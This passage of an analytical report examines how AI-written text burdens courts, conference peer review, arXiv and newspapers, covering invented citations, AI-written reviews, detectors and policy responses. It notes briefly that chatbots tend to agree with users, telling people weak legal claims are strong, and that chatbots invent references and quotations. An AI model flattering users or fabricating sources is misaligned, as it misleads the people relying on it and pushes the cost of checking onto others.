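The Stanford researchers tried to fix the calibration problem by using filings from Charlotin's database, which they knew came from AI because a judge had caught invented citations in them. They then estimated how many new complaints resemble those filings more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimate for 2026 was more than a third. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar level in San Francisco. Both figures exclude debt collection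 cases. Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) reports that the share among Santa Clara complaints by self-represented people rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. Calibrating on filings that got caught could tilt the estimate toward careless use, since a chatbot draft that someone has edited thoroughly will look less like them.

### How the cases end

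Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found little sign that easier filing had brought in weaker claims.

| Outcome | Before AI | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Cohen-Sasson compared the outcomes of complaints flagged as looking AI-written with those of other complaints from the same period. The comparison includes only complaints written without a form, in civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under other federal statutes. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Of the flagged cases, 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, but only 47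 flagged cases reached one, so this difference could easily be chance.

The two studies are compatible. Flagged complaints made up under a fifth of Cohen-Sasson's finished cases, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only a point or two. Part of that 7.5-point gap may be an artefact of timing. AI use grew over the period, so flagged cases are newer on average, and the newer cases that have already finished are disproportionately those that judges dismissed quickly. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem of unfinished cases but, unlike Shah and Levy, does not follow every case for the same length of time.

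If the gap is real, it could have several causes. Flagged complaints cite more law (a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the others), but federal judges at this stage mostly look for specific facts that make the claim plausible. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so someone with a weak claim may be told that it is strong. Drafting a complaint used to take enough work to put some people off, which Cohen-Sasson calls a "friction filter" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. The study can't separate these explanations.

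Flagged complaints also have more citations to check. At the median rates, a 5,000-word complaint contains about 30 citations if flagged and 22 if not.

### The Georgetown reply

Georgetown Law accepts that people use AI to write court filings, since "everyone is using AI to write everything", but argues that this doesn't make AI the reason they sue. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more low-income borrowers were falling behind on payments, which left them unable to afford a lawyer. Self-represented filings also rose during the last long slump, by 42% between 2008 and 2012, according to Georgetown Law's reading of Shah and Levy's own data.

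Sources disagree on how much they rose then. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, who makes a similar argument in Law360 Pulse, puts the rise at nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Shah and Levy describe the share of cases filed without a lawyer as stable at about 11% throughout. Some of the confusion comes from the records, since the share before AI is nearer 14% in a second federal data set that Shah and Levy use.

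Shah and Levy's model can't distinguish the effect of chatbots from the effect of financial hardship, because making lawyers harder to afford has the same result in the model as making it easier to file alone. The client in the earlier example would also file alone if money troubles made the $4,000 fee feel like $5,000. Growth in the simple case types and in nearly every state therefore fits either explanation.

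The number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell, although hardship would be expected to raise it because people who fall behind on debts get sued. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented people who get the $405 filing fee waived also fell, from 42.3% to 35.9%, whereas it should have risen if poverty were driving the increase in lawsuits. Those rates and the study's quarterly counts imply that filings with a fee waiver grew by about 31% and those without one by about 72%. Hardship may still have increased the number of poor plaintiffs, and it could explain more of the rise if many new plaintiffs earn too much for a waiver but too little to hire a lawyer.

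Georgetown Law also suggests that cutbacks in federal enforcement contributed to the increase. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People whom those agencies used to protect may now have to sue for themselves. This explanation is consistent with the types of cases that grew and with the timing of the largest jump, about 10,000 cases in fiscal 2025. It can't explain the roughly 8,000 extra cases a year that the courts were already receiving in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration. Immigration has also added to the courts' load. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a judge there expects civil filings to double this year because of both detention petitions and AI-assisted suits.

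The reply's general doubts about detectors are sound, but it wrongly describes the 1,600 complaints as all coming from self-represented people. Most came from lawyers, because the archive that Shah and Levy sampled depends on uploads from lawyers, journalists and researchers. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, as the Santa Clara figures suggest, the 18% figure is too low for them.

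The claim of better outcomes is partly right. Outright losses fell by six points, but dismissals rose by three, and a plaintiff whose case is dismissed has usually lost too. Losses and dismissals together fell from 79% to 76%, and settlements rose by three points. Because the number of cases also doubled, settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. That is a real gain for several hundred people every quarter, unless the settlements were worth very little. The records don't give their terms.

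Everyone got access to the chatbots at once, so Shah and Levy have no unaffected group for comparison, and they say they do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Yet they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, which is stronger than that caveat allows. Tashea's question of whether AI brings people to court who would otherwise have stayed away remains open. Asking a sample of new plaintiffs would help answer it.

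Georgetown Law's last objection is that Shah and Levy call the extra work a "burden", which it says blames people for using the only help they can afford. Shah and Levy count cases and docket entries and do not assign fault, but their figures do support the complaint about emphasis. Cases with lawyers account for about two thirds of the additional docket entries in the rough national estimate above, because they outnumber cases without lawyers five to one.

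Lawyers' filings need checking too, and only the court is there to check them when nobody contests the case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) includes an audit of 188 California debt collection cases that the collector won by default, usually because the person sued never responded. The audit found that 32% had defects requiring amendment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 4% had defects so serious that the collector should not have won.

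### The same tool on both sides of the door

Americans have no right to a lawyer in most civil cases. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gives the example of a homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 for a bathroom that was never built. When asked for a petition to sue the contractor, a chatbot produces a decent one, which the homeowner can file after small changes.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, told Law360 Pulse that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before suing four universities over his son's rejected applications. None took the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and one complaint has partly survived a motion to dismiss. In Vermont, self-represented suits rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all from immigration applicants asking a judge to make a slow agency decide. Shah and Levy quote an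 online guide whose author drafted the petition with a free chatbot, then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to review it because "I knew just AI wasn't enough".

Few self-represented people have their drafts checked like that. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that New York's rules give them the same duty to review a filing as a lawyer, but it found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI legal writing. The court and the other side must check whatever these litigants don't, and the $405 filing fee is the same for a 10-page complaint as for a 300-page one. When Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota dismissed one such suit, he wrote that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them.

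Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that courts could keep the gains in access despite growing caseloads if they carefully adopted AI themselves (2025). Shah and Levy note that guidance from the federal judiciary currently bars judges from using AI to draft opinions.

James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her whole case. Tyminski, who was on the other side, thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

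## Peer review at computer science conferences and on arXiv

A scientific conference can reject papers but relies on volunteers to decide which ones, whereas a federal court must accept every lawsuit and has salaried judges. Computer science conferences publish much of the field's important research, and the largest now review tens of thousands of papers at a time.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is the largest machine learning conference. In 2026, NeurIPS reviewers had four weeks, from May 29 to June 25, to read their assigned papers. Authors saw the reviews on July 22 and had five days to write a rebuttal. Reviewers then spent a week discussing the papers with the authors and another week discussing them in private. Each paper's area chair, a more senior volunteer who handles a batch of papers, had to write a recommendation by August 17. Authors learned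 the result on September 24.

### What the reviewing costs

The main track of NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In 2025, 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs handled the submissions. A NeurIPS fact sheet counts 21,921 reviewers, perhaps because it includes the smaller tracks. Submissions rose 128% in five years. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* puts the rise at more than 220%, probably because 2025 had 2.28 times as many submissions as 2020.

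In *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count 7,896 main-track papers for that year. These must be accepted papers, because the number they give for ICLR, a rival conference, matches the number ICLR accepted. If NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of submissions, as in 2025, it received about 32,000.

Each paper gets at least three reviews. The time per review varies a great deal, but if the average is four hours, which is a guess, NeurIPS reviewers spent about 259,000 hours in 2025, or 144 working years of 1,800 hours each. At $50 an hour, that is $12.9 million of unpaid work, or $600 per submission. With 32,000 submissions, the total comes to about 384,000 hours. If the true average is two hours or eight, these totals halve or double.

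The table applies the same four hours to two other venues. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published its number of reviews, 76,139. For ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences on language processing, the estimate again assumes three reviews per paper.

| Review round | Submissions | Reviewers | Estimated hours per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
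| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 13 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 17 |
| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 15 |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 19 |

Authors pay for none of this directly. Reviewers give up evenings, or their universities and companies pay for the time without having agreed to. Someone can therefore submit a chatbot's draft for almost nothing and use up about $600 worth of other people's work. According to Ma, such a system can last only if the cost of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the community can give. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) shows how quickly a venue can approach that limit. Between January and May, submissions rose 62% while the number of reviewers rose 23%. The number of qualified area chairs rose only from 1,415 to 1,424, so each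 had 12 papers to handle instead of about seven.

In 2025, growth forced NeurIPS to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, so more of them were doing the job for the first time. Its program chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with an author, then stayed silent or critical in discussions with the area chair. Long rebuttals add to reviewers' work, and chatbots make them easy to write.

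### What reviewers let through

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, searched 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. It found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, about one paper in 95. The Decoder describes one reference with the authors "John Doe and Jane Smith" and one paper with 15 invented citations. GPTZero was promoting a new citation checker, so it had a reason to look for alarming examples, but anyone can check whether a reference leads to a real source. At least three reviewers had reviewed each of the 51 papers.

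Other computer science venues have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched everything published at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference. Half of them came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the set. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on teaching computing, after a manual check of 464 candidates. The proceedings of the field's SIGCSE symposium contained three invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, so a search for the title alone would have found a match.

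ICLR (2026) tried to catch fabricated references before review. Its software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English, so area chairs checked every flagged reference and program chairs checked again. At least three people examined each flagged paper. The conference rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without review, known as desk rejection, and let authors appeal.

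Suppose 2% of ICLR's 19,525 submissions contained an invented reference, and the software caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 10% of the other papers. It would flag about 2,300 papers, five out of six of which would have no invented references. If three people spent ten minutes each on every flagged paper, the work would take about 1,150 hours. That is a lot for a few dozen chairs, but less than half a percent of the time reviewers spend in the same round. Conferences therefore have enough reviewer time to check whether references exist, and the 51 NeurIPS papers probably got through because nobody ran the check.

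Some reviewers also leave the work to AI. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a chatbot had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 submission and asked for help on social media. Pangram, the detector company whose software Shah and Levy used on court complaints, then tested about 75,800 reviews. It judged 21% to be fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. In a control test of more than 10,000 reviews from 2022, Pangram labelled none as fully AI-generated and only 12 as edited by AI, so false alarms can't account for the 21%.

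At four hours each, those 16,000 or so reviews represent about 64,000 hours of checking that authors expected a person to do. Some of these reviewers may have read the paper carefully and used a chatbot only to write up their notes, but a detector can't distinguish that from doing no work. Each reviewer had five papers to finish in two weeks, which gave them a motive to let a chatbot do the work. Fully AI-generated reviews were much longer than human ones and gave higher scores on average, 4.4 against about 4.1. Authors still had to answer them. The Decoder reports that one group withdrew its paper in protest, saying reviewers had criticized it for leaving out experiments that were in the text.

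ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told the area chair when both classified one as entirely AI-generated, but it didn't penalize reviewers on a detector's result alone. The area chair then had to decide whether the review was any good, so careless reviewers made more work for a busier volunteer.

### One paper in 277

The most widely quoted figures on invented references come from medicine. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited at least one paper that didn't exist. The rate reached one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The original is a research letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. It covers biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 18, 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a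 free archive of journal articles, but doesn't cover NeurIPS or arXiv.

Topaz's group scanned 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references. They could check only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, which points to a record in the main medical index, so they left out the other 23% (HealthDay, *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, 2026). They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The true rate is probably higher, because the check would miss any invented reference without an identifier. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold over the period, and the twelvefold rise in many headlines presumably counts references instead of papers.

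These papers had already passed peer review. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the ones his team flagged remain uncorrected. Doctors and the people who write treatment guidelines may still rely on them.

A second study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does include computer science. The researchers examined 111 million references from the repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central. They looked up each title in two large scholarly databases. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic references and cleaned up badly extracted titles, and the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Until late 2022, a small and roughly constant share of titles failed to match each year because of typing errors and obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as the normal error rate and count only the excess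 since then as AI fabrications.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to the end of the year gave an estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central holds mostly journal articles, although Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) describes all four sources as preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. PubMed Central accounts for 8,140 of the estimated 12,738 invented references in August 2025, so nearly two thirds were in papers that reviewers and editors had probably seen.

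*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two studies side by side, and their estimates for the medical literature are far apart. The PubMed Central papers studied by Zhao and colleagues have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about one invented reference for every seven papers. Topaz's group found only one affected paper in every 458. Their figure is a minimum, because they confirmed individual cases and skipped references without identifiers. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues assumes that the normal error rate has not changed since 2022. If authors now cite more material that the databases miss, some of the excess is not fabrication. Closing the gap would take a great deal of such material, though, and both studies found that the sharp rise began in mid-2024.

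Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. After journal review, 85.3% of the preprints' invented references remained. Most papers with invented references contained only a few, mixed in with real ones, which suggests that researchers accepted a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. These papers tend to come from newcomers. On arXiv, their senior authors had 62% fewer earlier publications than senior authors on comparable papers.

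### Whom each remedy burdens

arXiv is a free repository where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers without waiting for peer review. Volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't review them. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles, which summarise other people's research, unless they had already passed peer review. Ma links the change to AI, which lets people write papers without new results quickly, and cites a commentary that calls the flood a "survey paper DDoS attack", after the practice of knocking out a website with a mass of requests.

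The survey rule saves arXiv's moderators and readers time, but it passes the checking to journal and conference reviewers, who are also unpaid. An honest author may have to wait months to post a useful survey.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an AI model wrote. Such evidence includes invented references, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a note in a table telling the author to fill in real numbers. A moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal, The Next Web reports. After the year ends, banned authors can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted.

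The ban is easy to obey, since an author only has to read the paper and look up its references, but it is harder to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that arXiv can expect thousands of papers a year with invented references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. He added that if they punish only a few offenders, the rest have little reason to stop.

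arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. Suppose software flags 300 papers a month, and a moderator spends half an hour on each and a section chair 15 minutes. If one author in five appeals and each appeal takes another two hours, the total is 345 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. arXiv might find the money, since it is leaving Cornell University to become an independent nonprofit and can raise its own funds. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references in submissions get past arXiv's existing moderation, which was not designed to check references.

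The requirement that follows the ban sends banned authors to conference reviewers, so, like the survey rule, it shifts work to those reviewers. It also burdens newcomers most, because they are more likely to have cited a nonexistent paper and less likely to have another route to publication. It does not affect someone who uses AI to invent data and then proofreads carefully.

For 2026, the organizers of the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. They ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 969 submissions, rejected 178 (18.4%) without review, and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rule.

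The chairs used Pangram, which divides a paper into blocks of text and estimates the probability that AI wrote each one (NeurIPS, 2026). The paper's score is the share of blocks with a probability above 75%. With the usual blocks of about 300 words, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. The chairs worried that a few AI sentences could push a whole block above 75%, so they switched to blocks of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

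| Decision | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% or more | none | 77 |
| Rejected | 80% or more | an author had another rejected paper, or had sent several papers alone, at least one of them above the threshold | 79 |
| Rejected | 50% or more | authors denied using AI or left the question blank | 22 |
| Proof required | 80% to 90% | none | 123 |

When the chairs tried the stricter setting on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, it missed three, which scored below 90%. They also tested whether permitted uses such as proofreading would trigger the detector, using passages from ten papers written before ChatGPT, and none did. But even a detector that wrongly flagged one such passage in ten would flag none in a test of ten 35% of the time. It is more reassuring that none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects scored even 50%.

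The chairs write that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work", and they think it wrong for the research community to have to tell responsible users from careless ones. An author who has to supply proof must show a version of the paper from before the AI edits, another from just after them, and an analysis showing that the AI added no new substance. This is easy for someone who drafts in an online editor that keeps old versions. An author who worked offline and saved over each draft may be unable to supply this proof, however carefully they checked the text. The 178 could not make an ordinary appeal.

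Other organizers require authors to review papers in return for submitting their own. ACL Rolling Review increased the amount of reviewing it requires. In 2025 NeurIPS let its chairs withhold reviews from authors who were late with the reviews they owed, and reversed decisions on 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. These rules give the work to the people who create the demand, but a reviewer working under threat may do the minimum, perhaps with a chatbot, and co-authors are penalized for someone else's negligence. None of the rules described so far involves a submission fee. A fee that covered the full cost of reviewing, roughly estimated at $600 per paper, would shut out students without grants but barely affect a large company.

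STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is combining several such measures for its 2027 edition. The STOC 2027 program committee (2026), in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

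The names and videos take honest authors an afternoon or so, and they deter people who would be embarrassed to explain a paper they don't understand. They also save reviewers some time, because a reviewer can quickly hear whether an author knows why the proof works. Publishing the list has a drawback for authors whose papers STOC rejects, because their colleagues can infer the rejection. The cap stops only the most prolific authors. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026.

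### What a proof checker leaves to do

Theoretical computer scientists have an advantage over people who run experiments, because they can write a proof in the language of a checker such as Lean, which checks that every step follows from the ones before it. This takes a little computer time, and a reviewer no longer has to follow the argument line by line. Ma mentions one large project, a formal proof of a result called Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa, in which many people worked on separate pieces. Some weren't experts, but this did no harm because Lean accepts a piece only if it is right.

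But the program only checks the proof against a formal statement of the theorem, so someone still has to confirm that this statement means what the paper says. For example, a paper might claim to prove that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If its formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept a one-line proof of a trivial theorem, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Definitions are usually much shorter than proofs, so this check is quicker, but it takes someone who knows the subject.

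A reviewer also has to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters. If a review takes six hours, four of them spent on the proof, then 800 submissions with one reviewer each take 4,800 hours. If every paper came with a computer-checked proof, each review would take two hours, and 1,665 submissions would take 3,330 hours. The total would return to 4,800 hours at 2,400 submissions, three times the original number. Submissions could reach that level soon if authors can also produce proofs more easily.

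Understanding a proof takes work beyond checking that it is correct. A correct proof that nobody can explain settles its question, but other researchers can't easily use its ideas on the next one. The STOC video puts part of this work on the author, who has to understand the proof well enough to present it. Reviewers and readers still have to learn the proof for themselves.

### Judging which work matters

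If AI models could tell which research deserves attention, they could take over much of the remaining work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, for which experts had already labelled the better one. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human would agree on 77%.

Random guessing would be right half the time, so 60% is a weak result. On 92 pairs it means about 55 matches, and guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of several models, luck may have contributed to its score. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance and one below it. Between the two runs, models had improved greatly at mathematics and programming, where a computer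 can quickly check their answers.

Still, experts disagree with the labels nearly a quarter of the time, so the test partly measures one group's opinion. It also covers only proposals in a single field, and a finished paper gives a judge more information. For now, though, a conference that let a model choose which papers to read closely would do little better than choosing at random, and an expert would have to go through the submissions anyway.

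### Ma's blueprints

Ma's proposal aims to make a paper's validity easier to judge, but doesn't address novelty or importance. An author would submit the paper with a *blueprint*, a diagram of the argument that a person or a program can inspect piece by piece. Each box holds a claim, a piece of evidence, an assumption, a definition or a question. Arrows between boxes show, for example, that one supports or contradicts another. The idea comes from a tool that Lean users plan long proofs with, which marks each step that Lean has verified.

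Outside mathematics no program can verify a step in that way, so each box has a status that the author sets and a reviewer can dispute. A reviewer who doubts a claim attaches a "risk" box to it, and the author has to answer the objection or change the claim's status. About a dozen automatic rules check for structural faults, such as a claim marked as supported with no evidence attached. They only issue warnings, because software can't judge whether the evidence is any good.

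Some arguments don't break down neatly. Ma's own argument that effort no longer filters papers, for example, depends on how much work it takes to produce a paper relative to checking it, so facts about only one of these can't support it. Such joint reasoning goes in a "synthesis" box, in ordinary prose. Ma admits that authors could misuse the box to hide the hard part of an argument, so the software warns about suspicious ones.

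Ma expects that if the author records the structure of the argument once, later checkers won't have to rebuild it. Reviewers could also divide the work, so that one might examine the evidence for the main claim while another checks a citation and an AI model lists objections to a third part. Ma has built a working prototype but has not yet measured how much time it saves.

Whether a blueprint saves time overall depends on how many people check the paper. Suppose it takes an author ten hours and saves each reviewer an hour and a half of the four that a review takes. Three reviewers would save four and a half hours between them, so the total work would go up. Seven people would have to check the paper before the blueprint saved time. A widely read paper would easily reach that number, but one that three reviewers reject and nobody else reads would not, and NeurIPS rejects about three papers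 in four. Even when a blueprint adds to the total work, it moves work from volunteers to the person who wants the paper published, which may be worth the extra hours.

Ma says earlier attempts to publish science in structured form stalled because authors did the work and got nothing for it. Ma thinks this time could differ because AI agents can do much of the structuring. But a careless author can then also produce a blueprint with almost no effort, so blueprints no longer screen out low-effort papers. Ma concedes that people could generate plausible blueprints just as they generate plausible prose. The remaining benefit is that each claim points to specific evidence, so a reviewer can test a single link without reading the whole paper.

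Ma also says conferences may come to expect blueprints from authors while reviewers keep reading the full papers. Authors would then spend the ten hours and reviewers would save no time. Ma's first steps include a small trial that times reviewers on the same papers with and without a blueprint, which would show whether blueprints save them time.

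## Newspapers and magazines that published invented work

Checking is part of what a newspaper sells. An editor looks up a name once so that thousands of readers don't have to. In 2025 several well-known publications printed invented work. Most of the checks that would have caught it were short, but the people handling it assumed somebody else had done them.

### The summer reading list

On Sunday, May 18, 2025, subscribers to the Chicago Sun-Times received a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". It recommended 15 books by real authors, but ten of the books did not exist. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* that one of the invented books was *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller credited to Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*. The Philadelphia Inquirer had run its own edition of the guide three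 days earlier.

The writer was Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer working for King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and ready-made inserts to newspapers. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) reports that he asked ChatGPT for book recommendations, did not check them, and sent in a first draft that King apparently accepted without substantive changes. He freelances late at night after a day job and has seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. At that rate, someone who writes 500 words in an hour earns $15 an hour, or $10 an hour if they spend another half hour checking.

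King had a strict AI policy and said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). A policy that depends on disclosure works only if the writer is honest and knows that something is wrong. An editor at King would have had time to look up the books, because Buscaglia had put the package together in February.

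Neither newsroom saw the insert before it ran. Victor Lim, a vice president at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, says in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody at the company reviewed it, and that the company had not reviewed King's earlier inserts either. Because the insert came from a newspaper publisher, Chicago Public Media wrongly assumed that the publisher's editors had checked it. Readers saw the Sun-Times logo on the cover and assumed that the Sun-Times had checked it.

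Staff cuts probably contributed indirectly to the insert's publication. Two months earlier, 30 Sun-Times employees, about one in five and mostly writers and editors, had agreed to take buyouts, according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2025). Poynter, a journalism institute, put the expected saving at $4.2 million, or $140,000 per person. By Lim's account, the paper had not been checking inserts even when it had more staff. Chief executive Melissa Bell contrasted the insert with the summer coverage that the paper's own staff had produced for years. In her apology, quoted in Logan's *Chicago Sun-Times CEO sorry for AI-generated 'summer books list'*, she said the circulation department had chosen the insert to help keep the paper's finances stable.

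The Sun-Times could have afforded to check the guide. The columnist Eric Zorn points out in *Artificial Ignorance* (2025) that it normally charges subscribers at least $3 for each "premium edition", up to 11 times a year. If one person needed a working day to look up every book, name and quotation in the 64 pages, at $60 an hour, the check would cost $480, which the fees from 160 subscribers would cover. If King had done the work, one day would have been enough for every newspaper that bought the guide. Skipping the check lost the Sun-Times the whole fee, because it ended up waiving the charge for this edition.

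Unpaid readers did the checking. A book podcaster called Tina noticed the list and posted about it on Threads, and the novelist Rachael King then put it on Bluesky, where it spread, according to Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025). That was on Tuesday, two days after the Sun-Times printed the guide and five days after the Inquirer did. The Chicago writer Dan Sinker, in a post quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, takes the delay as a sign that readers didn't care either. That seems harsh, since most people who skim a summer guide have no reason to doubt that a book exists, and only readers who knew the authors' work were likely to see the problem.

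The other articles were harder to check. Kyle Kingsbury, a Sun-Times subscriber who blogs as aphyr, searched for sentences that the guide attributed to a neuroscientist in *Scientific American* and found no match anywhere. He also wrote to Howard Whiteman, a professor quoted on nocturnal animals, who replied that he could not recall saying those words to anyone. Beres and Warzel traced Mark Ellison, whom the guide presented as a national park employee. Ellison has written about hammocks, but he never worked for the park service or spoke to Buscaglia. The Sun-Times later reviewed the whole section and found more errors, according to Ground News' *Special section with fake book list plagued with additional errors*. One article quoted the chef Alice Waters from a magazine interview that did take place, so finding the interview would not have shown whether the quotation was real.

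King dropped Buscaglia, who took full responsibility. The Sun-Times promised to label licensed material and hold it to the same standard as its own journalism, according to Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*. If every newspaper that buys inserts does the same, they will all pay to check the same pages. It would be cheaper for them to demand proof that the syndicator had checked them.

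### Margaux Blanchard

Unlike the reading list, which passed through a chain of companies, the articles by "Margaux Blanchard" went straight from a freelancer to editors, who read them. Blanchard had bylines in at least six British and American publications from April 2025, and nobody has shown that such a journalist exists.

In May, Wired published a feature under Blanchard's name about couples who married inside games such as *Minecraft*. Its management later admitted that the story had no proper fact-check and no edit by a senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. Tobitt gives this account in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*, a report for the trade publication Press Gazette. Blanchard had answered the editor's notes promptly and politely. She aroused suspicion only after publication, when she could not supply the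 details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor then ran the story through two AI detectors, and both judged it likely to be human work. Wired settled the matter about two weeks after the story ran, through a closer reading, more correspondence and a check by the head of the research desk.

Wired replaced the article with a note that it did not meet editorial standards. The note did not mention that the people in the story might be invented, so it gave other editors no reason to check Blanchard's work. Two essays that Business Insider had published in April stayed online all summer, and Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, ran a Blanchard article about Guatemala in its latest magazine that August. Blanchard sent editors links to her earlier work, so each byline also helped her sell the next pitch. One editor had turned her down after finding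 that she had pasted her name over the real authors' on two academic papers. He wrote that he might have believed her if he had seen the names of the famous publications first. He would have taken a Wired byline as evidence that Wired had checked her, which it had not.

Jacob Furedi, who edits a small magazine called Dispatch, exposed Blanchard in August. She had offered him a story about Gravemont, a former Colorado mining town where investigators supposedly train with human remains. Furedi searched for the town, found nothing and asked how she had heard of it. She replied that "Gravemont doesn't advertise itself" and mentioned public records requests. He asked to see them, and she ignored him. Furedi tipped off Press Gazette, as Tobitt (2025) reports in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*. Tobitt's reporting consisted largely of searching for the people Blanchard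 had quoted. Business Insider removed its two Blanchard essays within two and a half hours of hearing from Tobitt.

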